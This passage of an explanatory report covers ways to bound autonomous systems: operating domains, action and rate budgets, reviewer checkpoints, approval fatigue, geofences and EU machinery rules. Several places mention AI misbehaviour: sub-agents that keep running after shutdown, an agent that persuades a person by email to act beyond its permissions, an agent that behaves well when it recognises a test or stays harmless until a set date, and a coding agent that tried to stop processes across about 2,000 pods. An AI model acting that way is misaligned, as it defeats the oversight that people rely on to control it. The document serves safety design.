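A domain can also fail to exclude unusual situations when every condition on the list holds. A fire engine may block a dry city street at noon, when the weather, road and light are all as the developer specified. The car is still inside its domain, but it needs to behave quite differently from normal.

On 8 July 2026 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), wrote to the developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of cars interfering with police and other first responders (NHTSA, 2026). Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The regulator called this a "functional insufficiency", told developers to concentrate on fixing it and announced meetings with them by the end of the month.

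In the letter, NHTSA also rejected the defence that emergency scenes are "edge cases", as developers often call unusual situations. It wrote that these scenes are "not rare or extreme". This is partly because a large fleet can meet them routinely even if they rarely come up in testing. If a car meets an emergency scene on average once in every 10,000 hours of driving, a 1,000-hour test has about a 90% chance of including none. A fleet of 3,000 cars that each drive 10 hours a day would meet about three every day. The letter gives no count of incidents or rate per kilometre, so it shows that the problem recurs but not how often.

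Excluding emergency scenes from the domain would not solve the problem, because nobody can predict where the next fire will be and the car would still have to recognise the scene before it could fall back. The usual fallback, stopping, may also be the wrong one. On 1 March 2026 a driverless Waymo car blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, forcing it to take another route. Centrum.cz's *Samořídící auta porušují zákony a blokují záchranáře*, a Czech news report, adds that a police officer moved the car by hand and that firefighters reported up to five more Waymo cars obstructing the way nearby. It is unclear whether those cars had stopped as a fallback, but a car that stops there as a precaution still blocks the ambulance. Stopping in place is usually safe for a weed robot, but a car in a narrow street may need to keep moving to be safe.

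Asking a person for help can also fail. A remote assistant may answer slowly, as happened during the San Francisco blackout, or give wrong information, as one did when a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus.

A developer can also know about a situation and still fail to deal with it. In late 2025, Waymo sent out a software update to stop its cars passing school buses with flashing red lights. The Straits Times reports that NHTSA has since opened an inquiry into nearly 3,000 of the cars, and that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

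Centrum.cz describes new California rules under which companies must answer emergency services within 30 seconds and clear their cars from an area within two minutes of an order to leave it. Police officers can then tell a company that a street is closed, so its cars don't always have to detect this themselves. However, someone at the scene has to find time to send the order, and two minutes is a long time for an ambulance to wait.

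A Streetsblog opinion article of November 2026 argues that regulators should test these situations directly. Manufacturers would have to show that a car recognises when it has left ordinary driving, takes a safe default action and lets authorised people intervene. The article accepts that the cars can be safer on average, and cites an insurance institute's finding that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers. But crash figures do not count blocked ambulances. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* announces that the agency has begun work on performance standards for driverless cars, which could include such tests. Testers would need to keep some scenes secret. Otherwise, a developer could train its cars on the exact scenes used, and the test would show little about how the cars handle others.

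### The counterpart for software agents

An organisation can restrict the conditions in which a software agent works. In version 1.5 of its framework, published in May 2026, IMDA recommends three kinds of limit. The first is to give an agent only the tools and systems its task requires, so a coding assistant that already has up-to-date documentation may not need to search the web. The second is on autonomy, which an organisation can reduce by making the agent follow a written procedure. The third is on the area of impact, which an organisation can limit by running the agent in a closed environment with little access to networks or data, and by preparing a way to take it offline if it malfunctions.

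Two companies in the framework use limits that resemble an operational design domain. By default, the drug company MSD lets agents built into other firms' software act only within that software. The suppliers have tested their agents there but may not have thoroughly tested actions across platforms. MSD's limit keeps each agent within the conditions it was tested in, as a carmaker does when it excludes snow from the conditions in which a self-driving car may operate. At Bank of Singapore, agents that draft reports on the source of a customer's wealth start only when a predefined workflow triggers them, and staff make the final decisions.

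Some of these conditions are much easier to verify than those on a road. For example, a computer can check exactly whether an agent has permission to open a database. IMDA therefore prefers blocking a tool outright to instructing an agent not to use it. Many limits on software agents, however, depend on what a request means, which is harder to check.

The software company Dayos faced this difficulty with the three tiers of internal IT requests described earlier. In the automated tier, which includes password resets and access requests, the agent proposes a solution and the employee who asked for help accepts it or objects. In the middle tier, the agent investigates problems such as failed connections between programs and proposes a repair for an engineer to approve. The withheld tier contains software releases and changes to security and permissions.

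The boundaries between these tiers are also vague. Granting an employee access to a system often means changing a permission, so the same request could seem to belong in either the automated tier or the withheld one. Dayos's agent also judges the urgency and complexity of each request itself. If it mistakes a risky request for a routine one, it could act without an engineer on the kind of request where the company most wanted one.

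Dayos relies on its fortnightly audits to catch such mistakes. For each automated request, the agent records the reason for its classification and how confident it was, and a reviewer examines a selection of these records. The company argues that errors in this tier do no lasting damage because every action is reversible. That is convincing for a password reset but less so for access. An engineer can withdraw access that the agent granted wrongly, but cannot undo what the employee read or copied in the meantime.

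IMDA also suggests requiring approval when an agent does something unusual, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. This rule can catch situations that nobody thought to list. But it would probably miss a wrongly granted request for access, because it looks much like a correctly granted one.

The framework presents the case in Dayos's favour. The company replaced its old ticketing system in 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licence fees. But its own account does not include how often the agent put a request in the wrong tier or how many of those errors the audits found. Dayos plans to reconsider automating some of the withheld requests as safeguards improve, and those two figures would be the most useful evidence for that decision.

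## Limits on the number, rate and duration of actions

Limits on how much an agent does are easier to apply than limits on the conditions under which it acts, because they need only a counter or a clock. A weed-spraying robot that strays into a lettuce field may not detect its mistake, but it can still count its sprays. A company could apply all four kinds of limit on how much an agent does to the same robot.

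| Limit | Weed robot | What the supervisor gains |
|---|---|---|
| Total actions | At most 2,000 sprays a day | A ceiling on the day's damage |
| Actions per minute | At most 10 sprays a minute | Time to notice a fault and stop the robot |
| Running time | Switches off after four hours | Assurance that a forgotten robot will stop |
| Actions between checkpoints | Waits for review after every 200 sprays | A chance to find a fault before it does more damage |

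If the supervisor needs five minutes to notice a fault and stop the robot, the rate limit of 10 sprays a minute keeps the damage to 50 sprays. Without it, a robot that can spray twice a second could spray 600 times. A rate limit alone does not cap the total. At 10 sprays a minute, a robot left running for a weekend could spray 28,800 times. The four-hour limit reduces that to 2,400.

A post on IET EngX, an online forum of the Institution of Engineering and Technology, advises firms to set separate caps on the size and speed of changes. It points out that a wrong decision that hardly matters for one support ticket becomes an incident when applied to 5,000.

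Time limits mainly keep agents from running indefinitely without anyone checking on them. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper from the AI company OpenAI, suggest that agents periodically "time out" until a person reviews and reauthorises them. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, apply the idea to sub-agents, which are agents that another agent starts to do part of its work. Sub-agents may keep running unnoticed after someone shuts down the agent that started them, so the report recommends giving each one a fixed lifespan.

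### Scattered errors and repeated errors

Suppose each spray has a 0.1% chance of hitting a beet plant, and errors are independent. The chance of at least one error in *n* sprays is 1 − 0.999^*n*, which is about 5% for 50 sprays, 18% for 200 and 63% for 1,000. Shavit and colleagues similarly argue that when an agent must perform a long sequence of actions correctly, failures that are rare for each action become likely over the whole sequence.

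Limiting the number of actions between checks matters more when an error can spoil later work. A robot that kills one beet plant per 1,000 sprays on average will still do so if the sprays are divided into 20 batches of 50. But if a coding agent misreads a file at step 100 and builds on the mistake, the next 900 steps may be worthless, and an early check would prevent most of that wasted work.

Errors can also share a cause. A robot that mistakes beets for weeds could destroy the whole field if nothing limits it. With a working checkpoint every 200 sprays, it destroys at most 200 plants before a person reviews its work. Reaching the checkpoint early can also be a warning sign. A robot that normally sprays every 12 seconds takes 40 minutes to reach it, but if it sprayed every plant it passed, it would run at its rate limit and get there in 20.

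The checkpoint works only if the robot waits and the reviewer recognises the fault. If reviewers have a 50% chance of catching the fault each time, the robot destroys 400 plants on average.

### The price of a checkpoint

If each review takes 3 minutes, checking 1,000 sprays in batches of 50 takes 20 reviews, or an hour. Checking them in batches of 200 takes 15 minutes. But at four seconds a photograph, a reviewer can look at 45 photographs in 3 minutes, which is nearly all of a batch of 50 and less than a quarter of a batch of 200.

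Reviewers can find a repeated fault by checking a sample. If one spray in ten hits a beet plant, 45 random photographs have a 99% chance of including at least one such spray. If the rate is one in a thousand, the chance is about 4%. A company that is mainly worried about repeated faults can therefore space out its checkpoints and have reviewers check samples. Reviewers have to look at every photograph to find rare, scattered errors, however the company divides the photographs into batches.

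*Beyond Code Generation* (2026), a paper on software development with agents, treats human attention as a budget alongside money and risk. It counts giving approvals, clarifying instructions and debugging against that budget. Reid and colleagues propose a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds it, the system would have to slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. The agents' rate limit would then depend on how fast people can review.

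Deciding how many actions a task should need is harder. One approach is to see how many a competent person takes. In *CLASHarness* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, human solutions took 10 steps on average and never more than 18, and each agent had a limit of 20. Claude Opus 5 ran out of steps in only 0.5% of rounds, while Gemini 3.5 Flash ran out in 89%. Doubling the limit raised Gemini's success rate from 3% to 13%, but the model still ran out of steps in 44% of rounds, partly because it repeated commands and reread files. A low limit can therefore stop an agent that keeps repeating itself, but it doesn't prevent a harmful mistake made before the agent reaches the limit.

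It also helps if the agent reports which limit stopped it. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run computer networks, describes separate budgets for tool use, text, time and the risk of a forbidden change. A supervisor might give more time to an agent that ran out of it, but should look more closely at one that stopped because its risk estimate was too high.

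### What a count leaves out

**Severity.** A limit on the number of actions doesn't limit how much harm each one can do. A robot allowed to spray only once could still empty its tank onto one spot. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) proposes that agents serving bank customers also have a limit on how severe the consequences of each action can be. For example, an agent could pay small refunds by itself but would have to refer larger ones to a person. The paper adds that this limit is not enough, because many small actions add up. If each refund were limited to €100, 5,000 mistaken refunds of €99 would still cost €495,000. The bank therefore also needs a cap on the total value.

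**Bundled actions.** A single command can contain thousands of actions. The AI company Anthropic reports that its coding agent, Claude Code, once tried to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 pods (the units in which a computer cluster runs programs), but an automatic check stopped it. A limit on the number of commands might have counted that as one action.

Even in a simple case, the effect of a limit on actions depends on how they are counted. *RSIGame* (2026) describes agents that develop video games. Reviewers may take 60 actions to try out a game, but a key press counts as one action however long they hold it, and waiting doesn't count. Under that rule, holding a robot's nozzle open along an entire row would count as one spray. The weed company could avoid the problem by counting millilitres of herbicide instead of sprays.

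If the company divides work among eleven robots that run the same faulty software, and each has a budget of 200 sprays, they can destroy 2,200 plants before their first reviews. The company could instead allow 400 unreviewed sprays across the fleet and halt every robot if one fails its review. At normal speed, the fleet would reach that cap in about seven minutes, so the company would have to review samples or run fewer robots.

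Software agents can start sub-agents. Reid and colleagues recommend capping how many sub-agents run at once, how often they call other software and how many computing resources they use. Shutting down an agent should also shut down its sub-agents.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes a budget that carries over when one agent delegates work to another. Each resource, such as a database, has a score between 0 and 1 for the damage its misuse could do. An agent may use a resource only if the resource's score is within the agent's remaining allowance, and any agent it delegates to inherits the amount already used. If the first agent has used 0.6 of an allowance of 1, the next cannot use anything with a score above 0.4. The paper proves that delegation along a chain can never expand the set of resources an agent may use, as long as the count is cumulative. If an agent starts two sub-agents in parallel,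 they must share one counter, because otherwise each could use the full remaining 0.4.

An agent can also get around its limits through people. Shavit and colleagues give the example of an agent that is allowed to send emails and uses one to persuade someone to take an action that the agent is not allowed to take. Counting the agent's actions or scoring each email would not necessarily reveal this.

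### Regulating agents by how long they act alone

Some of these limits could become legal requirements. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, argues that the law should restrict how many actions an advanced agent may take without human involvement, because he is concerned about human extinction and irreversible global catastrophe.

Osogami begins with the computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. But agents also gain ability from the computation they use while working. This computation is harder to regulate, because several copies of an agent can work in parallel or reuse one another's results, and because training and use are hard to separate in an agent that keeps learning.

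He then considers judging each action by the state of the world in which the agent takes it. This works in simple simulations, but nobody can observe the full state of the real world or list every state that might lead to a catastrophe. An agent's actions are easier to observe, and its developers decide which ones are available, so they can remove any that are dangerous by themselves, such as launching a nuclear weapon. The remaining danger comes from combinations of actions, and longer sequences allow more combinations.

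From this he derives the rule that an agent may take *T* actions in a row once there is enough evidence that all sequences of *T* − 1 actions carry very low risk. The agent must then either stop or continue under a person's close supervision. Developers would tell a regulator which actions the agent may take, how they count actions, how many the agent may take unsupervised, and what evidence shows that shorter sequences are safe.

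The proposal's strengths are that the regulator does not have to predict how a catastrophe would begin and that the developer has to write down what the agent can do. But the evidence would be very hard to collect. As with the weed robot, there are far too many possible sequences to test them all, so a regulator would have to rely on a sample. After three million runs without a catastrophe, it could be 95% confident that the risk is below about one in a million per run, provided later runs resembled the tests. Osogami himself warns that an agent might recognise a test and behave well, or act harmlessly until a set date, and in either case later runs would not resemble the tests.

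One more action can also matter more than all the earlier ones. For example, an agent may spend nineteen steps preparing a payment and send it on the twentieth. Osogami claims that the set of dangerous sequences grows with length, not that every longer sequence is more dangerous. This is a reason to limit the number of actions, but it doesn't follow that *T* actions are nearly as safe as *T* − 1.

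A limit on the number of actions between checkpoints also relies on each run starting from a normal state of the world. If a person approves the agent's work at a checkpoint without reviewing it properly, the next run starts from whatever state the agent left behind. A hundred runs of 200 actions could then do as much harm as one run of 20,000.

Osogami proposes that agents working together count their actions jointly, but acknowledges that he has no solution for agents that work together by chance. He also leaves open which actions should count and how to ensure that an agent stops at its limit. He expects developers to define actions in ways that let their agents do useful work, but the same incentive would lead them to count a large bundle of actions as one.

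The proposal is therefore more convincing as a requirement to declare and justify a limit than as a formula for extending it. Testing is more practical for a machine with few possible actions, such as the weed robot. But the robot's worst errors depend more on which field it is in than on how long it has been working, so evidence from 199 sprays in beet would not justify a spray in lettuce.

### How long agents run and how people approve

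Most agents in use in 2025 had short runs. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build agents. Among the 60 deployed or pilot systems with data on the number of steps, 68% took at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. In interviews, developers said they limited the steps because of complex problems, unpredictable planning and delays. The respondents probably came disproportionately from the researchers' own networks, and the paper cautions against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

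Anthropic used Claude Code usage records in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) to measure how long the agent worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one stretch in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. A later study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), found that each instruction led to about 10 actions on average and sometimes more than 100. The typical figure was about five for novices and 12 for experts.

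These averages don't show the runs that are hardest to oversee. One engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* left an agent working from 10 p.m. until 5 a.m. This is only an anecdote, but a seven-hour run could contain far more actions than a person could quickly review the next morning.

People also supervise differently as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring the work, but acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks. Users most often interrupted it to supply missing context or corrections, or because it was slow or doing too much, so the interruption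 rate does not measure how often they stopped something dangerous.

When Claude Code asks for permission, users approve 97% of requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably harmless, so this alone does not prove that people approve without looking. Stronger evidence comes from a coding experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary request, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's engineers call this loss of attention "approval fatigue".

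Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so both checks together would have stopped just under 90%. But Anthropic was testing its own product, the testers were not working on their own projects, and the announcement does not report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the experiment. The results show that frequent approval requests can be a weak check, but not that a classifier can replace people everywhere. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

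If reviewers of the weed robot caught a repeated fault at only 13.6% of checkpoints, the robot would destroy about 1,470 plants on average, rather than 200. They would probably do better, since a batch full of dead beet is easier to notice than a single command. Users of Claude Code also reject 39% of its plans. Some rejections may be matters of taste, but they suggest that people pay more attention to a few substantial decisions than to many small ones. The weed company might do better to have someone approve a map of intended sprays before the robot starts than to ask about each plant.

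Claude Code also goes back to asking the user for approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session. This limit counts only blocked actions, so Claude Code involves the user when there is some evidence of trouble. It doesn't catch harmful actions that the classifier fails to flag.

### From software to machines

The finding that people lose attention is the most likely to apply to machines, because it concerns the people who supervise them. The exact rates may differ, since a farm worker sees photographs instead of commands and may own the crop.

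The lengths of software runs are much weaker evidence of how long a machine should work alone. A programmer can often test code before releasing it and restore an earlier version if it fails. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions taken through its general service for developers were irreversible. But a weed robot working at its maximum rate would make 450 sprays in 45 minutes. Nobody could undo them, and the damage might not show for days. Where results are harder to check, Anthropic expects people to move more slowly, or in a different way, from approval to monitoring.

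Anthropic's data include some apparently physical tasks, such as moving containers of metallic sodium in a laboratory. But the company classified the actions with its own model and could not tell which were simulated.

Records from machines would be better evidence. *HERA* (2026) describes an agent that performs measurements on real quantum devices. An operator sets safety limits that the agent may not change, then grants it autonomy. The agent checks the equipment against a list and can run measurements by itself only if every item passes. If it detects a possible danger to the equipment, it stops, and the operator must run each measurement until they grant autonomy again. The study lists every message the operator sends after granting autonomy as an intervention, however minor. The weed company could likewise record the number of sprays between interventions, along with the reason for each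 intervention and any damage that reviewers found later. It would need the damage records because a long run without an intervention could still include harmful sprays.

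## Limits on physical area, speed and force

An action budget does not depend on where the weed robot is, so it would not stop the robot from rolling through the hedge onto a road. To keep it in the field, the company could build a fence, which would also keep people out. But fences are expensive and cannot confine a drone, so many machines rely on a *geofence*, a boundary defined by coordinates. A geofence is not a physical barrier, so it works only if the machine detects that it is getting close and can stop in time.

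### How a geofence works

The company first records the boundary, for example as the coordinates of the field's corners. *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2021) calls this a keep-in geofence, because it confines the machine to an area. Other geofences keep drones out of places such as airports. Most geofences are static, but software can draw a dynamic one during a flight, such as a sphere around another drone.

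While the robot works, it estimates its position, usually from satellite signals, and predicts where it would stop if it braked now. If that point is close to the boundary, the robot has to brake immediately, because braking only on reaching the boundary would carry it across.

Some systems give a warning before they stop an agent. Safeguard, a drone system, surrounds each no-fly zone with a termination area and a warning area. *GPS-Triggered Adaptive Trajectory Control and SDR-Based RF Jamming for UAV Geofencing* (2026) simulates drones flying at 5 to 50 metres per second and proposes a warning zone one kilometre deep, because faster drones leave less time to react. A drone flying straight at the boundary would cross that zone in 200 seconds at the lowest speed and 20 seconds at the highest.

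Designers also have to decide what a machine should do if it crosses its boundary. In *DesCert* (2022), a drone that wind has carried too high or too far gets five seconds to return to a point safely inside the boundary. If it succeeds, it continues its mission. Otherwise it lands, reports its location to the ground station and ends the mission. A brief gust therefore doesn't ground the drone, but the drone may spend five seconds outside its area.

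### The safety margin

*EU H2020 Gauss project. Geo-Fencing Software System* (2019) explains that a drone needs a buffer zone because its inertia carries it forward while it stops or turns. If a vehicle brakes at a steady rate, basic mechanics gives the zone's width.

The robot may be closer to the boundary than it calculates, so the margin must include the position error. The robot also keeps moving at full speed until its brakes engage, and covers its speed multiplied by the reaction time. Finally, it needs room to brake. Stopping takes speed ÷ braking rate seconds, and the robot's average speed during that time is half its initial speed, so it travels speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate). Together:

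safety margin = position error + speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

Suppose the robot drives at 5 m/s, reacts in 0.5 seconds, brakes at 2.5 m/s² and knows its position to within 1 metre. The margin is 1 metre for position error, 2.5 metres travelled before it reacts and 5 metres of braking, or 8.5 metres in total. In a field 100 metres square, this margin leaves the robot a square 83 metres on each side, which is 31% less area. If a person has to stop the robot and takes 5 seconds instead of 0.5, the margin grows to 1 + 25 + 5 = 31 metres.

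| Who stops the robot | Margin | Loss in a 100 m square | Loss in a 1 km square |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot, after 0.5 seconds | 8.5 m | 31% | 3.4% |
| A person, after 5 seconds | 31 m | 86% | 12% |

Small areas therefore need automatic stopping. In a field 62 metres wide, a robot that relied on a person to stop it would have nowhere to work. Five seconds is also optimistic, because a supervisor with eleven robots usually isn't already watching the one that needs to stop. She can still stop a robot for reasons the geofence doesn't cover, but the company shouldn't count on her to keep it in a small field.

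The margin depends heavily on speed because braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 10 m/s the robot needs 26 metres, about three times as much as at 5 m/s. If wet soil halves the braking rate, the margin rises from 8.5 to 13.5 metres, so the company must either calculate the margin for the worst ground it allows or forbid the robot to work in the wet. The formula also treats the robot as a point, so if the satellite antenna is 1.5 metres behind the front bumper, the company must add 1.5 metres.

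Slowing down recovers much of the lost land. At 1 m/s, the margin is only 1.7 metres and the small field loses 6.7% of its usable area. Even if a person takes 5 seconds to respond, the margin at that speed is only 6.2 metres. The robot could drive at full speed in the middle of the field and slow down near the edge, but it must finish slowing before it enters the strip where only the lower speed is safe. In this example, it would have to start slowing about 9 metres from the boundary.

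### Wrong positions and wrong maps

All of this depends on the robot's estimate of its position. *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (2020) describes a case study in which a reconnaissance drone's recorded path briefly crossed its geofence several times, and suggests poor position estimates as a possible cause. Estimates can be poor because satellite signals bounce off surfaces or too few satellites are in range, and repeated small errors can add up to a large deviation from the planned route.

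A position error can make the robot stop when it hasn't crossed the boundary, or it can hide a real crossing. The formula should therefore use a position error close to the worst the company expects in that field. An average error of 1 metre would be too small, because the robot would often be further off than that.

Someone can also interfere with the signals deliberately. A jammer drowns them out, so the receiver can no longer determine its position. The robot can detect this and stop, but it should do so promptly, because its uncertainty about its position grows as it moves. False signals are more dangerous because they can make a robot on the road calculate that it is in the middle of the field, so its geofence does not stop it.

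One defence is to compare the satellite position with the distance measured by the wheels. If the satellite position jumps 20 metres while the wheels have covered 5, the robot should stop. But wheels slip, and if the wheel measurement can be wrong by 2%, the two estimates could differ by 10 metres after 500 metres of driving even without an attack. That is more than the whole margin. An attacker who shifted the false position slowly could stay within that tolerance. Markers at the ends of the rows would let the robot regularly correct its position without relying on satellites.

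Even if a robot knows its exact position, it will stop 3 metres too late every time if its map places the hedge 3 metres too far out, so the company should add the map's error to the margin. Maps also go out of date. On 20 December 2024, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) temporarily restricted drone flights over 51 utility sites in New Jersey and New York, according to Popular Science's *New DJI drone policy could fuel even more conspiracy theories*. A drone using the previous day's map would have treated those sites as open.

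### Speed, force, payload and range

A geofence limits where a machine goes, and limits on speed and force reduce the damage it can do there. A 200-kilogram robot has 2,500 joules of kinetic energy at 5 m/s but only 100 joules at 1 m/s, because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed. Lower speed also gives a supervisor more time to notice a problem and act. A limit on force doesn't give the supervisor more time, but it reduces the harm if she acts too late.

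A payload limit can restrict what the robot can do even if its software fails. If each spray is one millilitre, a half-litre tank limits the robot to its budget of 500 sprays without a counter. A lighter load also shortens the braking distance. If a full tank increases the robot's mass from 200 to 300 kilograms and the brakes supply the same force, the distance needed to stop from 5 m/s increases from 5 to 7.5 metres.

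A limit on range works in a similar way. A drone with enough battery for ten minutes at 10 m/s can fly at most 6 kilometres in still air, whatever its navigation system calculates. The limit is crude, since a 5 m/s tailwind would add 3 kilometres, but jamming cannot remove it. The company can use it to narrow the search for a lost drone.

### Industrial robots that share space with people

Factories traditionally put robots behind fences, so that a person could enter only when the robot had stopped. The main international safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, now also covers robots that work close to people. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the third edition of the standard's first part, appeared in February 2025. According to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety firm, the second part has absorbed an earlier specification for collaborative robots, ISO/TS 15066, and its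 three methods:

- **Hand-guided control:** a person moves the robot by hand.
- **Speed and separation monitoring:** sensors track the distance to people, and the robot slows or stops before it can touch them.
- **Power and force limiting:** the robot may touch a person, but designers restrict how hard.

Speed and separation monitoring is like a geofence whose boundary moves with the person. The separation distance must allow for how far both the person and the robot move before the robot stops. Suppose a person approaches at 1.6 m/s while a robot arm moves towards them at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 2.5 m/s². The arm takes half a second to stop and covers 0.3 metres, while the person covers 0.8. With 0.1 metres added for sensor error, the arm must begin stopping when the person is 1.2 metres away. If it has already slowed to 0.25 m/s, 0.46 metres is enough. These figures are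 illustrative and do not come from the standard. A robot that slows in stages can therefore keep working while people are fairly close.

Force limits are useful where people and robots have to work within reach of each other. IBF Solutions reports that such robots usually work without safety fences, so contact can happen, for instance when someone reaches into the work area by mistake. The robot may clamp a person's hand against a surface so that they can't pull it away. The danger also depends on what the robot is holding, because a gentle push that is harmless with a padded gripper can injure someone if the robot is holding a knife.

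ANSI, the American standards institute, lists a method for testing the maximum force of "Class I" robots among the changes in the 2025 edition. IBF Solutions expects the vast majority of industrial robots to fall into Class II, which has stricter requirements. The new edition also covers cybersecurity where it affects safety. Someone who can change a robot's speed limit remotely can remove the protection it gives.

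The standard applies to industrial environments and excludes airborne robots, military robots, and service robots in places open to the public. A factory can train the few people who enter a robot's workspace, but a farm crossed by a footpath has walkers, children and dogs, so its robots must operate safely around people who know nothing about them.

### What European law requires

From 20 January 2027, autonomous machines on sale in the European Union must comply with the machinery regulation mentioned earlier. There is no transition period (Gowling WLG, *UK Machinery Legislation*, 2026). Annex III of the regulation contains the detailed safety requirements and defines autonomous mobile machinery as mobile machinery that can perform its essential safety functions in its travel and working area "without permanent interaction of an operator".

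Such machinery must have a supervisory function "where relevant". Section 3.2.4 requires this function to give the supervisor alerts and "a complete and accurate view of the operation, movement and safe positioning" of the machine. Apart from stopping and restarting the machine, the supervisor may use the function only to move it to a safe position and state. To do so, she must be able to see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices must be working. If the supervisory function is inactive, the machine "shall not be able to operate".

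These rules support several oversight tasks, but they don't require anyone to watch the machines all the time. The regulation defines the supervisory function as "remote non permanent surveillance", and section 3.2.4 sets no maximum number of machines per supervisor. A company could therefore comply with the rules and still give one supervisor more alerts than she can handle.

The regulation also doesn't rely on the supervisor for basic safety. Section 3.3 requires the machine's control system to perform its safety functions by itself, even when someone gives it orders remotely. This is consistent with the calculation for the small field, where a person would react too late to keep the robot inside.

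Section 3.3.3 requires one or both of two protections for the working area, depending on the risk assessment. One is to have the machine work in "an enclosed zone fitted with a peripheral protection system comprising guards or protective devices". The other is to equip it with devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby. A field therefore doesn't always have to be fenced. A geofence alone would be a doubtful substitute for the enclosed zone, because it doesn't keep people out, even if it keeps the robot in. The weed company would probably choose obstacle detection and also use the geofence, since the manufacturer has to specify the working area in the instructions.

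According to Gowling WLG, manufacturers must design machines that learn so that they stay within defined limits however their behaviour changes. CEMA adds that the manufacturer's risk assessment must cover how such a machine will behave after it goes on sale, particularly where it moves and what tasks it performs. For example, a robot that learned a faster route along the headland would still have to stay within the boundary.

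The EU has already amended the Machinery Regulation through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package to simplify AI rules. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. It does not change the current wording of Annex III, but it obliges the European Commission to add requirements for high-risk AI to the annex. These must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the requirements would otherwise have come directly from the AI Act, and that the aim was to spare manufacturers two overlapping sets of rules.

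Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* objects that the change leaves a gap until 2028. It gives the example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague and never triggers the emergency brake, with no record of why. Manufacturers can follow standards written for the AI Act in the meantime, but the article argues that standards cannot create protections that the law doesn't guarantee. EUROGIP points out that the existing safety requirements still apply in full. Both points are correct. The forklift must still be safe, but its maker has fewer specific duties about training data and human oversight of the AI.

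The gap may affect few machines at first. The UK's business department explains in its *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026) that AI in a machine counts as high-risk only if it is a safety component and the machine is in a category subject to outside assessment. The department expects relatively few machines to meet both conditions at present. The weed robot's software for detecting people might qualify, but its software for telling beet from weeds probably would not.

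### Effects that cross the boundary

A robot can stay in its field while its herbicide does not. Suppose the nozzle is half a metre above the ground and releases fine droplets that fall at 0.25 m/s. They stay in the air for two seconds. In a wind of 15 km/h, or about 4.2 m/s, they can travel roughly 8 metres. Coarser droplets that fall at 1 m/s travel about 2 metres. (The calculation ignores evaporation and the weaker wind near the ground.)

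The nozzle therefore needs its own boundary, further inside the field on the downwind side. The margin that stops the robot isn't enough, because a robot can drive slowly and safely to within 1.7 metres of the hedge and still spray the neighbour's lettuces. The company could make the nozzle's boundary depend on the wind, or tell the robot to use coarser droplets near the edge.

Section 2.4.5.2 of Annex III sets a separate rule for machines that apply pesticides. Manufacturers must design them to deposit the product on target areas, minimise losses to other areas and "prevent drift of plant protection products to the environment". They must also test for this and give detailed conditions of use for different environments in the instructions. Supervisors need these safeguards because a camera that follows the robot will show it well inside its boundary even when fine spray is blowing out of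 the frame.

Drones have a similar problem when they fail. If a drone's motors stop while it is flying at 10 m/s at a height of 50 metres, it falls for about 3.2 seconds and lands some 32 metres further on, or slightly less because of air resistance. The *EU H2020 Gauss project* paper warns that even a light drone can hit someone on the ground fast enough to injure them. A drone that fails just outside a geofence drawn at the edge of a playground could therefore still hit the children inside.

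Other effects reach much further. A drone can photograph a garden from outside it, and herbicide can wash into a stream days after the robot has left. Limiting where the machine can go would not contain these effects, so the company has to restrict the camera or the chemical directly.

### DJI's removal of enforced no-fly zones

A manufacturer that enforces a geofence in software can remove it the same way. DJI, a Chinese company and the world's largest maker of small drones, introduced geofencing in 2013. Fortune (2015) described how DJI's drones compared their position, determined by satellite, with a map of no-fly zones, warned the user and would not fly into restricted airspace.

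On 13 January 2025, DJI stopped blocking drone flights in no-fly zones in the United States. DJI (2025) announced that its apps would show official FAA data and that former no-fly zones would become "Enhanced Warning Zones", where the operator receives an alert but can fly on. DJI had begun making the same change in the United Kingdom, Belgium, France and Germany a year earlier, according to heise online's *DJI no longer wants to prevent drone flights in no-fly zones*.

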